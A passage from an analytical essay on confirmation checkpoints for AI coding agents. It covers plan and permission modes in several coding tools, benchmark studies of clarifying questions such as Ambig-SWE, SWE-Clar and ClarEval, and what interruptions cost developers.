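Claude Code lets a team enforce the wait with hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points. According to Anthropic's guide, hooks apply every time, while instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file that the agent reads at the start of every session, are only advisory. A team could therefore write a hook that blocks edits until the developer has confirmed the agent's reading.

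Claude Code's plan mode normally tells the model to research and propose changes without making them and, according to Anthropic, blocks edits until the developer approves the plan. The model can still run shell commands to explore. A second model, called the classifier, reviews these commands where it is available. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the developer about any command outside a built-in read-only set.

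The block does not apply in sessions where the user has made the "bypass permissions" mode available. In those sessions, only the instruction keeps the agent waiting. This may affect many people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic was changing the default when it published that figure, so the share may have fallen since.

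When the plan is ready, the developer can approve it and let Claude work in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or send Claude back to planning. In auto mode, the plan is the last routine checkpoint before the work is finished, so any misreading that the plan doesn't show will probably end up in the code.

Claude Code also has a tool, AskUserQuestion, that presents multiple-choice options and lets the developer type a different answer, which matches the second of the four formats. Anthropic notes that these questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude explores the code before it asks. Claude Code does not answer them for the developer in any permission mode.

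But most of this is optional. From version 2.1.283, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. In auto mode, edits go ahead without a permission prompt, and the classifier checks for actions that are dangerous or go beyond the request. It would probably allow an edit that removes rows from the wrong export. Anthropic made the change partly because users approve 97% of permission prompts, often by habit. Those prompts did not check the agent's reading of the request, but auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the developer's prompt or a skill (a saved set of instructions) relies on them.

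Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, has a similar plan mode. It restricts the agent to a subset of tools and prevents it from changing any file except its own plans. An `ask_user` tool lets the agent offer options or request missing information before it presents a strategy for review. In March 2026, Kipruto and colleagues announced that plan mode was "enabled by default", meaning only that it was available to everyone. A developer still had to switch to it, ask for a plan or choose it as the starting mode in the settings.

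GitHub's Copilot CLI comes closer to confirming its reading of a request. GitHub (2026) describes an `ask_user` tool that can ask follow-up questions and "confirm assumptions about feature scope". In plan mode, Copilot does this before it writes any code.

OpenAI's Codex has a plan mode that gathers context, asks clarifying questions and builds a plan. The *Codex Manual* also suggests that developers with only a rough idea ask Codex to interview them and challenge their assumptions. In early 2026, Rao's change to the Codex source code, *Feat: request user input tool*, let the model use a tool to ask up to three questions at once, with instructions to prefer one. Cunningham's change, *Improve Default mode prompt (less confusion with Plan mode)*, limited the tool to plan mode, so a developer who started Codex in its ordinary mode at the time would not have seen these structured questions.

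It is less clear what stops Codex from editing during planning. *The Forge*, an independent tutorial, describes the rule against editing as an instruction to the model and advises pairing it with a separate read-only mode that blocks writes. The tutorial is weaker evidence than OpenAI's documentation, and OpenAI may have changed this since. OpenAI recommends read-only mode to people who want to plan without making changes. In its March 2026 documentation, the default mode asked for approval to edit files outside the workspace but not inside it.

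Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI describe plans and questions in these modes, but none of their descriptions includes a confidence figure for the agent's reading of the request, so a developer who wants one has to ask for it.

### Rules that demand 97% confidence

Some developers ask the agent to state how confident it is that it understands the request. *Follow-up Question Instruction*, a rule that one developer published for others to copy, forbids changes "until you have 97% confidence that you know what to build". The agent must ask follow-up questions until it reaches that figure, and must show its percentage in every reply. In the rule's example of a correct reply, the agent starts with "Confidence: 92%" and asks for clarification of particular points. Developers try such rules, but that is no evidence that the rules work.

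This rule correctly has the agent rate its confidence that it knows what to build, rather than its chance of writing working code. But the rule is only an instruction. It is worded to override nearly all other instructions, yet the harness doesn't check the number or block an edit that comes too early. The same model that is inclined to start work also decides whether it has reached the threshold.

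A more basic problem is that the rule never requires the agent to state its reading. An agent could reply "Confidence: 98%" to the request about duplicates, start deleting rows from the wrong file, and still be following the rule. The developer would see a high number but no stated reading to compare with what they intended. A safer rule would require the agent to state its reading at any level of confidence, and use the number only to decide whether the agent must wait for an answer.

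### Waiting for a yes or going ahead

A coding agent can confirm its reading explicitly or implicitly, a choice Jurafsky and Martin describe for spoken dialogue systems. A travel system that has heard "Berlin" might confirm it explicitly by asking, "Do you want to fly to Berlin?" or implicitly by asking, "When do you want to fly to Berlin?" After the implicit question, a caller who wanted Bern has to interrupt the system's line of questions to correct the mistake.

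A coding agent confirms implicitly when it states its reading and starts work without waiting for a reply. A statement such as "I'm removing rows with a repeated email address from the customers download" takes a few seconds to read and doesn't delay the work. If the reading is wrong, a developer using Claude Code can press Escape to stop it and then restore an earlier state, because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it. Anthropic cautions that these copies don't cover changes made through shell commands. Implicit confirmation may be enough for a small edit made while the developer is watching.

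Going ahead without confirmation is riskier when the developer isn't watching. They may have started a long task in auto mode and gone to lunch, so their silence doesn't mean they agree with the agent's reading. If the reading is wrong, every further edit may build on the mistake. The agent should wait for an explicit yes when nobody is likely to see its stated reading in time to correct it, or when the work would be hard to undo, even if it is fairly confident.

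According to Anthropic's tool reference, Claude Code's structured questions normally stay open until the developer answers, but the developer can set them to close after one, five or ten minutes without input. Claude is then told that the developer may be away and continues on its own judgment, though it can ask again later. The timer doesn't run while the terminal reports that its window is in focus. Plan approval never times out, so an agent that must have its reading confirmed before it edits can rely on a plan but not on a timed question.

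An agent can also lose less time waiting for a reply by starting with work that every likely reading requires. In the pagination case, both infinite scroll and numbered pages required the server to send memes in batches. The agent could have stated its reading, changed the server and left the page unchanged until the developer replied. That would have broken the strict rule against editing before confirmation, but a wrong reading would have wasted little work, because the developer could have kept the server change under either design.

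## Experiments on clarifying a request before coding

Agents usually build more of what the user wants when they settle missing details before coding. In the experiment closest to a checkpoint, a small model completed 6% of its tasks without contacting the client and 49% after a conversation. But most of the evidence is about agents that ask a simulated user questions, and very little is about agents that state their reading of a request for a developer to confirm.

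In these experiments, researchers take a task whose full requirements they know, withhold some of them, and compare agents that can ask for the missing requirements with agents that can't. They then check whether each agent built the right thing by running tests written for the full requirements. This gives a clear measure of success, but how much asking helps depends on what the researchers withhold and who answers the agent's questions.

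### Ambig-SWE: repository tasks with details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose issues human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary, with instructions to omit enough detail that a coding agent couldn't solve the issue from the summary alone. Six models, all well behind those of late 2026, then worked on the issues as agents that could edit files and run commands: Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder.

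Each agent worked under three conditions. In the full condition it received the original issue, and in the hidden condition it received only the summary. It could not ask questions in either. In the interaction condition it received the summary and had to question a simulated user before solving the issue. GPT-4o played this user and had the original issue, the developers' discussion of it and the paths of the files that needed changing. If the answer wasn't in that material, it replied that it didn't have the information.

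Every model solved significantly more issues with interaction than without, by up to 74%, and significantly more again when given the full issue. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its solve rate on full issues, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku reached up to 80%, Deepseek 59% and Llama 54%.

Those percentages are easy to misread. If an agent solves 60 issues with full information, 40 with the summary and 54 after asking questions, it has reached 90% of its full-information rate but recovered only 14 of the 20 issues it lost when details were missing.

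#### Does the agent notice the gap?

In the interaction condition, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back helpful details and instructed it to ask for them. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore separately tested whether agents notice that something is missing. They randomly gave each agent either the full issue or the summary, made questions optional, and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the agent to ask.

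| Model and encouragement to ask | Summaries on which it failed to ask | Full issues on which it asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Sonnet 4 more accurate, but it mostly made Llama ask about everything, and Qwen never asked. The summaries obviously lacked detail compared with the full issues, so subtler gaps are probably harder to notice. An unconditional checkpoint depends less on the agent noticing gaps, because the agent has to state its reading whether or not it notices any.

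#### Does it ask useful questions?

Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much an agent learned by converting the text it had before and after the conversation into vectors and measuring the distance between them. Qwen 3 Coder scored highest, at 0.179, but asked 6.0 questions on average. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with 4.0 questions, and Llama scored 0.101 with 2.6. The measure is crude because it gives a detail that decides the whole task no more weight than one that doesn't matter.

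The models differed in the kinds of questions they asked. Llama asked whether a bug had any known workarounds, which the simulated user had no information about. The Claude Sonnet models tended to look through the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. When a summary mentioned a method failing on byte input, Sonnet 3.5 asked which method and learned that it was `Header.fromstring`. Deepseek often asked about implementation details that the user couldn't be expected to know.

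All of these are clarifying questions. Asking which method is failing doesn't reveal what the agent plans to do about it.

#### Does it use the answer?

An answer did not always change what the agent did. When Qwen 3 Coder asked which files needed changing, it often searched the code again anyway and found the same files itself. It solved 52% of the issues where it had obtained file locations and 55% of the others. Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% with file locations and 38% without, but it asked for them on only 9% of issues, and those issues may have differed in other ways.

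Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku extracted almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku solved 26.8%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this as a sign that using an answer well matters as much as getting it. Another explanation is that Haiku is the weaker programmer, since both models came about equally close to the results they achieved when given the full issue.

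Conversation can also make an agent less successful. Deepseek solved fewer issues after a conversation that didn't yield file locations than it did with no conversation. It had only 30 turns for each issue and spent many of them searching for the error. Asking helped Sonnet 4, which had up to 100 turns, solve more issues, but it took about 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

### SWE-Clar: no implementation until the conversation ends

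The setup in *SWE-Clar* was much closer to a checkpoint. Agents could inspect the supplied files and talk to a simulated client, but they had to end the conversation before implementing anything and couldn't return to it afterwards. The client confirmed or corrected any interpretation an agent proposed, even if it wasn't phrased as a question.

The benchmark has 100 tasks based on real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra searched the original messages between client and freelancer for requirements missing from the first request, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the resulting tasks. The coding agent received the incomplete request and a starter project. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client and had the complete requirements. A second copy of Luna reviewed each of the client's replies before the agent saw it.

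When the agent ended the conversation, the researchers saved everything it had learned and started two separate runs from that point. In one, the agent built the software and passed the task only if the software passed every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answered questions about what the client wanted, with 512 questions across the 100 tasks. A judge model gave one point for a correct answer and half a point for a partial one. The runs had to be separate because a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" could alert the agent to a rule it had missed.

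For the two cheapest models, the researchers also ran the tasks with no client contact and with the complete requirements supplied at the start.

| Model and score | No client contact | Conversation first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, clarification score | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
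| GLM-5.3 Flash, clarification score | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

The conversation raised Luna's pass rate by 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33 to 53) and Flash's by 34 points (25 to 43). Both intervals exclude zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

The scoring magnifies the effect, though, because each task has about five requirements and failing one fails the whole task. Counted by individual requirement, Luna's pass rate rose from 37.5% to 82.7%. Some of the gain also came from learning how the tests would call the software. The instructions told agents to ask about entry points, inputs and outputs, which the researchers had fixed in advance. An agent that built what the client wanted but named a field differently could fail. In an existing project, a coding agent can often find such names in the code.

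#### Stronger models still miss requirements

Nine models went through the standard procedure. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of tasks with a clarification score of 87.5%. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and scored 84.0%, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60% and scored 84.3%. Flash passed the fewest tasks, and Luna had the lowest clarification score. Models that captured more of the requirements generally produced more working software (correlation 0.89), but this doesn't show that better questions led to better software, because a stronger model may be better at both.

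Agents tended to stop asking too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. The agents could still infer some of the others from the starter project.

Agents sometimes misunderstood a requirement even after the client had fully disclosed it, explaining it incorrectly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time and incompletely another 2.4% to 14.9%. Asking more questions would not have revealed these mistakes, because the agents already had the information. Telling the client how they understood the requirement might have, but the agents gave their explanations only after the conversation had ended, when the client could no longer correct them.

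#### What confirming the reading might have added

The paired runs in *SWE-Clar* give a rough estimate of how many failures a final confirmation could have prevented. With GPT-6 Astra, 11.1% of individual requirements failed their tests, but the model had explained about two-thirds of those correctly, so confirming its reading would not have helped with them. With GLM-5.3 Flash, 23.2% of requirements failed, and the model had explained only about a third of those correctly. A client who corrected every wrong or incomplete explanation could therefore have prevented at most 3.5% of all requirements from failing with Astra and 15.4% with Flash.

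This estimate is optimistic for a checkpoint because it assumes that the client notices every mistake and that the agent implements every correction properly. The agents were also answering questions about particular requirements, which revealed errors that might not have appeared in a general summary of the task.

In one case, Luna correctly wrote that its program should report an error for malformed historical data but accept a valid empty history. However, its code first converted any data it received into a list, so an invalid empty object became a valid empty list and the program reported no error. A client could have confirmed Luna's explanation without preventing this bug.

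#### Asking first or asking along the way

Luna and Flash both did worse when they could alternate between asking questions and coding than when they had to finish the conversation first. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Both models also explained the requirements less accurately at the end.

The paper suggests that new answers, old assumptions and half-written code became mixed up. Agents may also have put off questions and then finished without asking them. Either explanation is a reason to make the agent wait before it edits. However, the result comes from only two small models, and both workflows mainly involved questions. *SWE-Clar* didn't test whether proposing a full reading of the request works better or worse than only asking for details.

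### How many of the necessary questions agents ask

Benchmarks built from short programming problems can assess a model's clarifying questions more closely, because researchers know exactly which details they removed. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 419 problems from online programming platforms, and two PhD students deleted one to three necessary details from each. They wrote a key question and an answer for every deletion. The model could ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds, or write the program. GPT-4o compared each question with the key questions and returned the prepared answer if it found a match. Otherwise, the model received a reply that there was no ambiguity on that point.

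The tasks needed 1.65 questions on average. Most models asked fewer.

| Model | Questions asked per task | Problems solved after asking | Problems solved with complete text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |

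Models that asked more questions did not reliably solve more problems. DeepSeek asked about five times as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet both solved about 11 percentage points fewer problems than they did with the complete text. Many of the extra questions may not have been about the deleted details. Sonnet may also have guessed some details correctly or remembered the original problems, which were public. However, Fang and colleagues report that every model did better when it could ask questions than with the incomplete text alone.

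The best model asked for the missing detail 30% of the time when a problem lacked one. When two were missing, the best model asked for both only 8% of the time, and when three were missing, almost no model found them all. The models were much better at noticing that a unit or number of decimal places was missing than a rule for breaking ties. If a coding request leaves several choices open, an agent may therefore ask one sensible question and then proceed as if it had settled everything.

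To reward asking early, Fang and colleagues give a new key question asked on turn *i* a credit of

1 / log₂(*i* + 1)

A key question earns 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. The score is the model's total divided by the highest total possible in the number of turns it used, with that number capped at the number of missing details. The highest average score was 0.30 out of 1. But a model can score well by stopping early. If a problem lacks three details and the model asks one key question before writing the program, it gets a perfect score with two details still missing. The hit rates above are a clearer measure of coverage.

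Newer models still fail to ask for most of the missing details. *CONTRA* ran the same benchmark with its standard prompt and found that GPT-5.5 asked for 15% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32%, both at a low reasoning setting. About 59% of GPT-5.5's questions were useful, so its main weakness was asking too rarely. The paper also tested the Claude Code and OpenHands harnesses with the small model Qwen3.8-27B, and their F1 scores for asking the right questions were only about 0.10 and 0.11 out of 1.

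#### Better coverage when the gaps are obvious

Agents did much better in *ClarEval*, which has 750 short programming problems. GPT-4o rewrote each problem in three ways: omitting the goal, omitting a necessary constraint, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Three senior engineers checked the rewrites. The eleven systems tested were told to ask about anything ambiguous rather than guess, and a scripted user matched keywords in their questions to prepared answers.

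GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing constraints over a conversation, taking an average of 1.49 turns to reach each one. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0% in 1.90 turns, and Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% in 2.40. Fewer turns don't always mean better questions, because the average covers only the constraints a system recovered. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, averaged 1.58 turns but recovered only 39.6% of the constraints. GPT5-Coder kept its average low by putting several questions into one message, which still takes the developer time to answer.

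The benchmark's other measure, coverage of the key questions about the user's goal, is harder to trust. GPT5-Coder scored 0.867 on its first reply alone and 0.529 over a whole conversation. Later questions in the same conversation can only add to coverage, so either the model behaved differently in the two settings or the scoring differed.

*ClarEval* also reports the largest effect of any of these experiments. GPT-4o solved 8.94% of the ambiguous problems and 89.02% when it received the missing details. But GPT-4o didn't have to ask for those details, so the difference only shows what perfect clarification could achieve. Some of the ambiguous requests were also impossible to guess. For example, a request to add up the even numbers in a list became a request to write a function to "process" the list.

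#### Errors that questions would miss

Two failures that Fang and colleagues describe suggest a limit to this line of work. In one, a programming problem said that a stack started with 100 cards, and the annotators deleted a later sentence saying that the stack would always contain at least one card. A model then wrote a program that started with an empty stack and crashed, although the remaining text still gave the starting number.

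Another problem asked for the shortest palindrome that began with a given string. The annotators deleted an example in which `ABC` became `ABCBA`. Although the text still asked for the shortest palindrome, the model's program turned `ABC` into `ABCCBA`, which is a palindrome but one letter too long.

Fang and colleagues attribute both errors to the deleted details. But the text that remained ruled out both programs, so the models also misread it. Neither misreading left an obvious gap that would prompt a question. If the model had stated its reading with an example ("`ABC` will become `ABCCBA`"), a user who wanted the shortest palindrome could have corrected it. These are only two cases, but for mistakes like these, confirming a reading should work better than asking for missing information.

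### Why a simulated user probably makes clarification look better

A developer who gets a question from a coding agent may be in a meeting, may not know the answer, or may answer a slightly different question. Simulated users avoid these problems, apart from occasional mistakes. They reply to every message immediately, and the results don't account for the time they spend. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

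A program can answer wrongly even when it has the complete requirements. In *SWE-Clar*, the supervisor sent back 561 of the simulated client's 4,418 draft replies. More than half of those 561 contained an error, so at least 300 replies, or about 7% of the total, were wrong at first. The supervisor's review corrected most of them before the coding agent saw them. Developers have nobody to check their replies, so more errors would reach the agent.

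When a real client had changed a requirement during an Upwork job, the researchers also gave the simulated client the final version from the start. The real client might not have been able to state that version on the first day. In the original conversations, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The rest came later, some perhaps because the client hadn't thought of them earlier. A checkpoint before the first edit likewise can't confirm preferences that the developer forms later.

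In some respects, simulated users are less helpful than people. The client in *SWE-Clar* had instructions not to volunteer requirements the agent hadn't asked about, whereas a real client might add, "And guests shouldn't see this page." The scripted user in *ClarEval* told agents to follow standard practice if their question didn't match its keywords. These restrictions could hide some of the benefit of talking with a real person. Simulated users also have every answer ready and never tire of questions. The restrictions probably don't outweigh that advantage, but no experiment described here measured both effects.

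Relying on simulated users is a bigger problem when testing confirmation than when testing questions. A simulated client that compares the agent's proposal with a written specification has a good chance of finding any conflict, but a developer compares it with an idea that may exist only in their head, and may approve a sentence that sounds about right. Results from simulated users therefore can't be used to estimate how often developers would catch a misreading.

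### Why a shortened specification may not resemble a real request

When experiments remove details from a finished specification, each missing detail has one correct answer that someone has already chosen, and the tests usually depend on it. In ordinary work, a developer may have no preference, or may need to see two designs before choosing. Many open choices don't matter, so an agent would benefit less from asking about each one.

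Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real GitHub issues that reviewers had marked as underspecified. The real issues contained more code, error messages, links and steps for reproducing the bug, some of which an agent could use to work out what the reporter meant. The summaries had lost most of this material, which probably made the simulated user more valuable than a real one would have been. However, some real issues were just as vague as the summaries.

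In *ClarEval*'s realism check, two experts rated 50 of its requests for naturalness and gave them an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. This suggests that the requests sound natural, but it doesn't show that they omit the same details as a request to a coding agent would. *SWE-Clar* is stronger on this point because the gaps in its requests came largely from what real clients had failed to mention.

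These experiments also focus on requests with missing information. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, underspecified requests seemed to explain fewer than half of the misreadings. A benchmark that creates misunderstandings by deleting information provides little evidence about the other misreadings.

The average benefit would also be smaller in a normal mix of requests. If one request in five were incomplete, and asking first raised success by 43 points on those but did nothing for complete ones, the average gain would be 8.6 points. The agent might still interrupt the developer on the complete requests.

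### The missing experiment

A direct test would give real developers the same coding agent for their own projects and randomly decide, for each request, whether the agent must stop at a checkpoint. None of the experiments described here does this. An early trial for *ClarifyGPT* (2023) evaluated GPT-4's clarifying questions with ten participants on two sets of short benchmark problems. The researchers then switched to simulated answers because working with people was expensive and hard to repeat. The TiCoder study also used real programmers, but they checked small functions for tasks the researchers had set.

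The test would need three groups of requests. The agent would start work immediately on the first group, could ask clarifying questions before starting on the second, and would have to state its full reading of each request in the third and wait for the developer to confirm or correct it. Comparing the last two groups would show whether confirmation adds anything to questions, which *SWE-Clar* can't show. All the requests should come from the developers' normal work, including perfectly clear ones, so that the experiment also counts needless stops.

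To measure wrong-target work, the researchers would need to know what each developer wanted before the agent influenced them. Straight after sending the request, the developer could write a short private note on the target, the behaviour and the scope. A reviewer who didn't know the request's group could later compare the note with the agent's first finished version. If the developer had changed their mind, the reviewer would record that separately, because it isn't a misreading by the agent.

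Total time should run from when the developer sends the request until they accept the result, including time spent reading the agent's message, time the agent spends waiting for a reply, and any rework. Researchers should record the developer's own working time separately, since an agent that waits through a lunch break delays the result without taking up the developer's attention.

Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If the agent worked on the wrong thing in 10% of requests without a checkpoint and 5% with one, each group would need about 430 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 4% and 2%, each group would need about 1,140. The lower rates may be more realistic, since the logs from Tang and colleagues suggest roughly one visible misreading for every 27 messages in an editor. The experiment would need even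 more requests if they came from only a few developers, because one person's requests tend to be similar.

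## What a checkpoint costs the developer

A developer has to read a checkpoint and answer it, and the agent can't start editing until they do. If they have turned to other work in the meantime, the checkpoint also interrupts that. A shorter message reduces the reading, but the agent still has to wait if the developer is at lunch when the question appears.

Reading is usually the smallest of these demands on the developer. The 86-word example message about the customer export takes about 20 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Deciding what counts as a duplicate could take longer, especially if the developer has to ask the accounting department. But without the checkpoint, the developer might have had to make that decision anyway, after seeing the wrong rows disappear.

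### A stop after ten seconds and a stop after ten minutes

Suppose the agent asks about the export ten seconds after the request. The developer is probably still looking at the screen and remembers which file they meant, so the exchange may take half a minute. If the agent asks ten minutes later, the developer may be reviewing a colleague's code. They would have to stop, remember what they asked for, answer, and find their place in the review again.

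| Where the developer is | What takes their attention | What delays the result |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the agent | Reading and answering | The time it takes to answer |
| Doing other work | Reading and answering, recalling the request, getting back into the other work | The time until they notice the question and answer it |
| Away from the computer | Reading and answering, recalling the request | The time until they come back and answer |

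Attention and delay should be counted separately, because time the agent spends waiting for an answer while the developer is at lunch takes up none of the developer's working time. The developer may still be annoyed to come back to a question when they expected a finished change.

### How long developers take to recover

The time it takes to get back into other work is the hardest burden to quantify. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), two researchers at Google Labs, put recovery from an on-screen interruption at 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. They attribute both ranges to a 2024 study, but they don't report how many developers took part or what counted as recovery, which could mean making the next edit or working at full speed again. The figures remain unconfirmed, so they don't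 justify adding 15 minutes of recovery time to every checkpoint.

The same paper cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, which found that interruptions people started themselves could be more disruptive than those from outside. If that holds for coding agents, a developer who keeps checking whether the agent has a question may be disrupted more than one who waits for a notification. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) summarises older research in which developers spent significant time rebuilding context after an interruption and became more frustrated and error-prone. It doesn't give a recovery time either.

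Even a well-measured recovery time might not apply to a checkpoint. Bui and Evangelopoulos caution that findings about real-time interruptions may not apply to messages from agents. A developer can often leave such a message until a convenient stopping point, which they can't do with a colleague standing at their desk.

They suggest estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from signs such as how fast the developer is editing, whether the editor is in focus, and whether an incident is under way. They found no evidence in the public documentation of five deployed coding agents that any of the agents calculated a meaningful estimate of this disruption.

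### Waits too short for other work

Many waits for an agent last a minute or two. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, most of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched the agent in case it made a mistake, though this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven picked up their phone or opened social media. Participants found it hard to choose between watching and doing something else because they couldn't predict how long the wait would be. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

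The researchers then gave 16 people two tasks each, either building small web tools or making short videos. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and were away from it for 35% of the waiting time.

In 76 seconds, a person can open their email but can't get far with anything that needs concentration. They also have to watch the agent, which may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. Pu and colleagues call this divided monitoring. Six of the 16 participants described having to break off a side task to check on the agent.

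A checkpoint can make this worse if the developer doesn't know whether one is coming. Suppose the agent searches the project for 76 seconds, asks its question, and then works for another few minutes. The developer may spend both waits watching for a message. The agent could help by saying at the start that it might have a question after a short search, and by saying after the developer answers that it expects no more questions. Promising a time would be harder. Pu and colleagues tried having a language model predict how long each wait would last, but dropped the idea because the predictions were inaccurate and usually overestimated the wait.

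The researchers' solution was Sidecar, a chat panel beside the main conversation that can read the agent's work but can't change it. It lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified, such as the formula for the number of dishes at a party. This is close to stating a reading of the request, except that the agent keeps working. With Sidecar, participants left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits, and six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working.

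Participants also found the work more mentally demanding, with the median rating rising from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, although they felt less scattered. One designer saw suggestions about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know how it had chosen the font and spacing. A checkpoint would similarly waste her time if it asked her to confirm technical choices she had no view on.

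The study used single sessions of about an hour with assigned tasks, and five participants said novelty had contributed to their interest. It describes short waits well, but it doesn't show how developers would behave after months of checkpoints.

### When one developer runs several agents

Four participants in the Sidecar study described running several agents at once. An idle agent is then less of a problem, because the others can keep working while it waits. But the developer will usually be busy with another agent's work when a question arrives, so answering nearly always means switching tasks.

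The load is easy to estimate. If *n* agents each stop once every *T* minutes, and each stop takes *c* minutes of the developer's attention, the share of the developer's time spent on stops is

*n* × *c* / *T*

If five agents each stop every 20 minutes to ask a question, the developer gets a question every four minutes on average. If answering takes one minute, including the time to switch tasks, the developer spends a quarter of their time on questions. If it takes four minutes, they do nothing else. Agents would start queuing for answers well before that point, because some questions would arrive together.

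Each message also has to make sense on its own. A developer who has just asked about the customer export will understand "Should I keep the newer row?", but one with five conversations open also needs to see the project, the original request and the file.

### Help the developer didn't ask for

The best field evidence on interruptions by coding assistants comes from tools that offer unrequested help. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of one such tool, ProAIDE, which the researchers built into the JetBrains code editor Fleet. Fifteen professional developers used it for five working days on their own projects. ProAIDE offered suggestions about code quality 229 times, after a developer made an ambiguous edit request, declined an AI edit, or committed code.

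Of ProAIDE's offers, the 35 that followed an ambiguous request are the most relevant to a checkpoint. When a language model judged that a request lacked context or referred to something undefined, ProAIDE showed a small banner in the editor. Developers opened the suggestions 46% of the time, dismissed the banner 23% and ignored it 31%. One developer was surprised that "simplify" didn't give the assistant enough information. A checkpoint could also surprise any developer who thinks their request is already clear.

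Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers made after a commit. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to timing, since a commit marks the end of a piece of work. Developers opened 46% of the 35 offers made in response to ambiguous requests, but that sample is too small to show that ambiguous requests are a worse moment for an offer. The 95% confidence interval for the 46% is roughly 30% to 62%, and it should be wider because the same developers contributed several offers each.

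Timing made a clearer difference after a declined edit, when developers dismissed 62% of 39 offers. One said the offers felt "like advertisement". By then, developers had a specific change in mind and had just rejected the assistant's attempt at it.

Kuo and colleagues also measured how long developers took to accept or copy suggested code after it appeared. The average was 45.4 seconds when ProAIDE started the conversation and 101.4 seconds when the developer did. The suggestions may have differed in length or difficulty, so their timing may not explain the whole gap. Developers would probably read a short checkpoint faster than a piece of code.

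#### What Codellaborator changed

The 2025 experiment by Pu and colleagues looked at how an assistant should appear on screen when it interrupts. Eighteen people programmed with three versions of an assistant called Codellaborator:

- One version responded only when the programmer prompted it or wrote a comment in the code.
- Another also started conversations and edited code on its own initiative, choosing moments between subtasks.
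- The full version added a visible cursor for the assistant and let conversations attach to particular places in the code.

When the assistant took the initiative without a visible cursor, people understood its responses faster than with the prompt-only version, but it disrupted their work and they were less aware of what it was doing. The full version, which added both the cursor and the attached conversations, disrupted them significantly less, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two additions.

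Some of the disruption probably came from the assistant changing code while the programmer was working on it, which can't happen while a checkpoint blocks edits. Programmers still need to see what the assistant is doing, so a checkpoint should make it obvious that the agent is waiting and hasn't changed anything. It could also appear next to the code it concerns.

#### Why a checkpoint on one's own request is different

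ProAIDE offered advice on code quality even after an ambiguous request, instead of asking what the developer meant. A checkpoint concerns a request the developer has just made, and their answer affects what they will get. This gives them more reason to read it, and if it arrives quickly, they still have the request in mind. The dismissal rates for unrequested help may therefore overstate how much developers would resent an early checkpoint.

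A developer who ignores an offer of help loses only that help, but if they ignore a checkpoint, the work they asked for doesn't start. Developers left 31% of ProAIDE's ambiguous-request banners unanswered, which was a minor failure for that tool. If they left the same share of checkpoints unanswered, almost a third of the requests would be left waiting.

### How often agents already stop to ask

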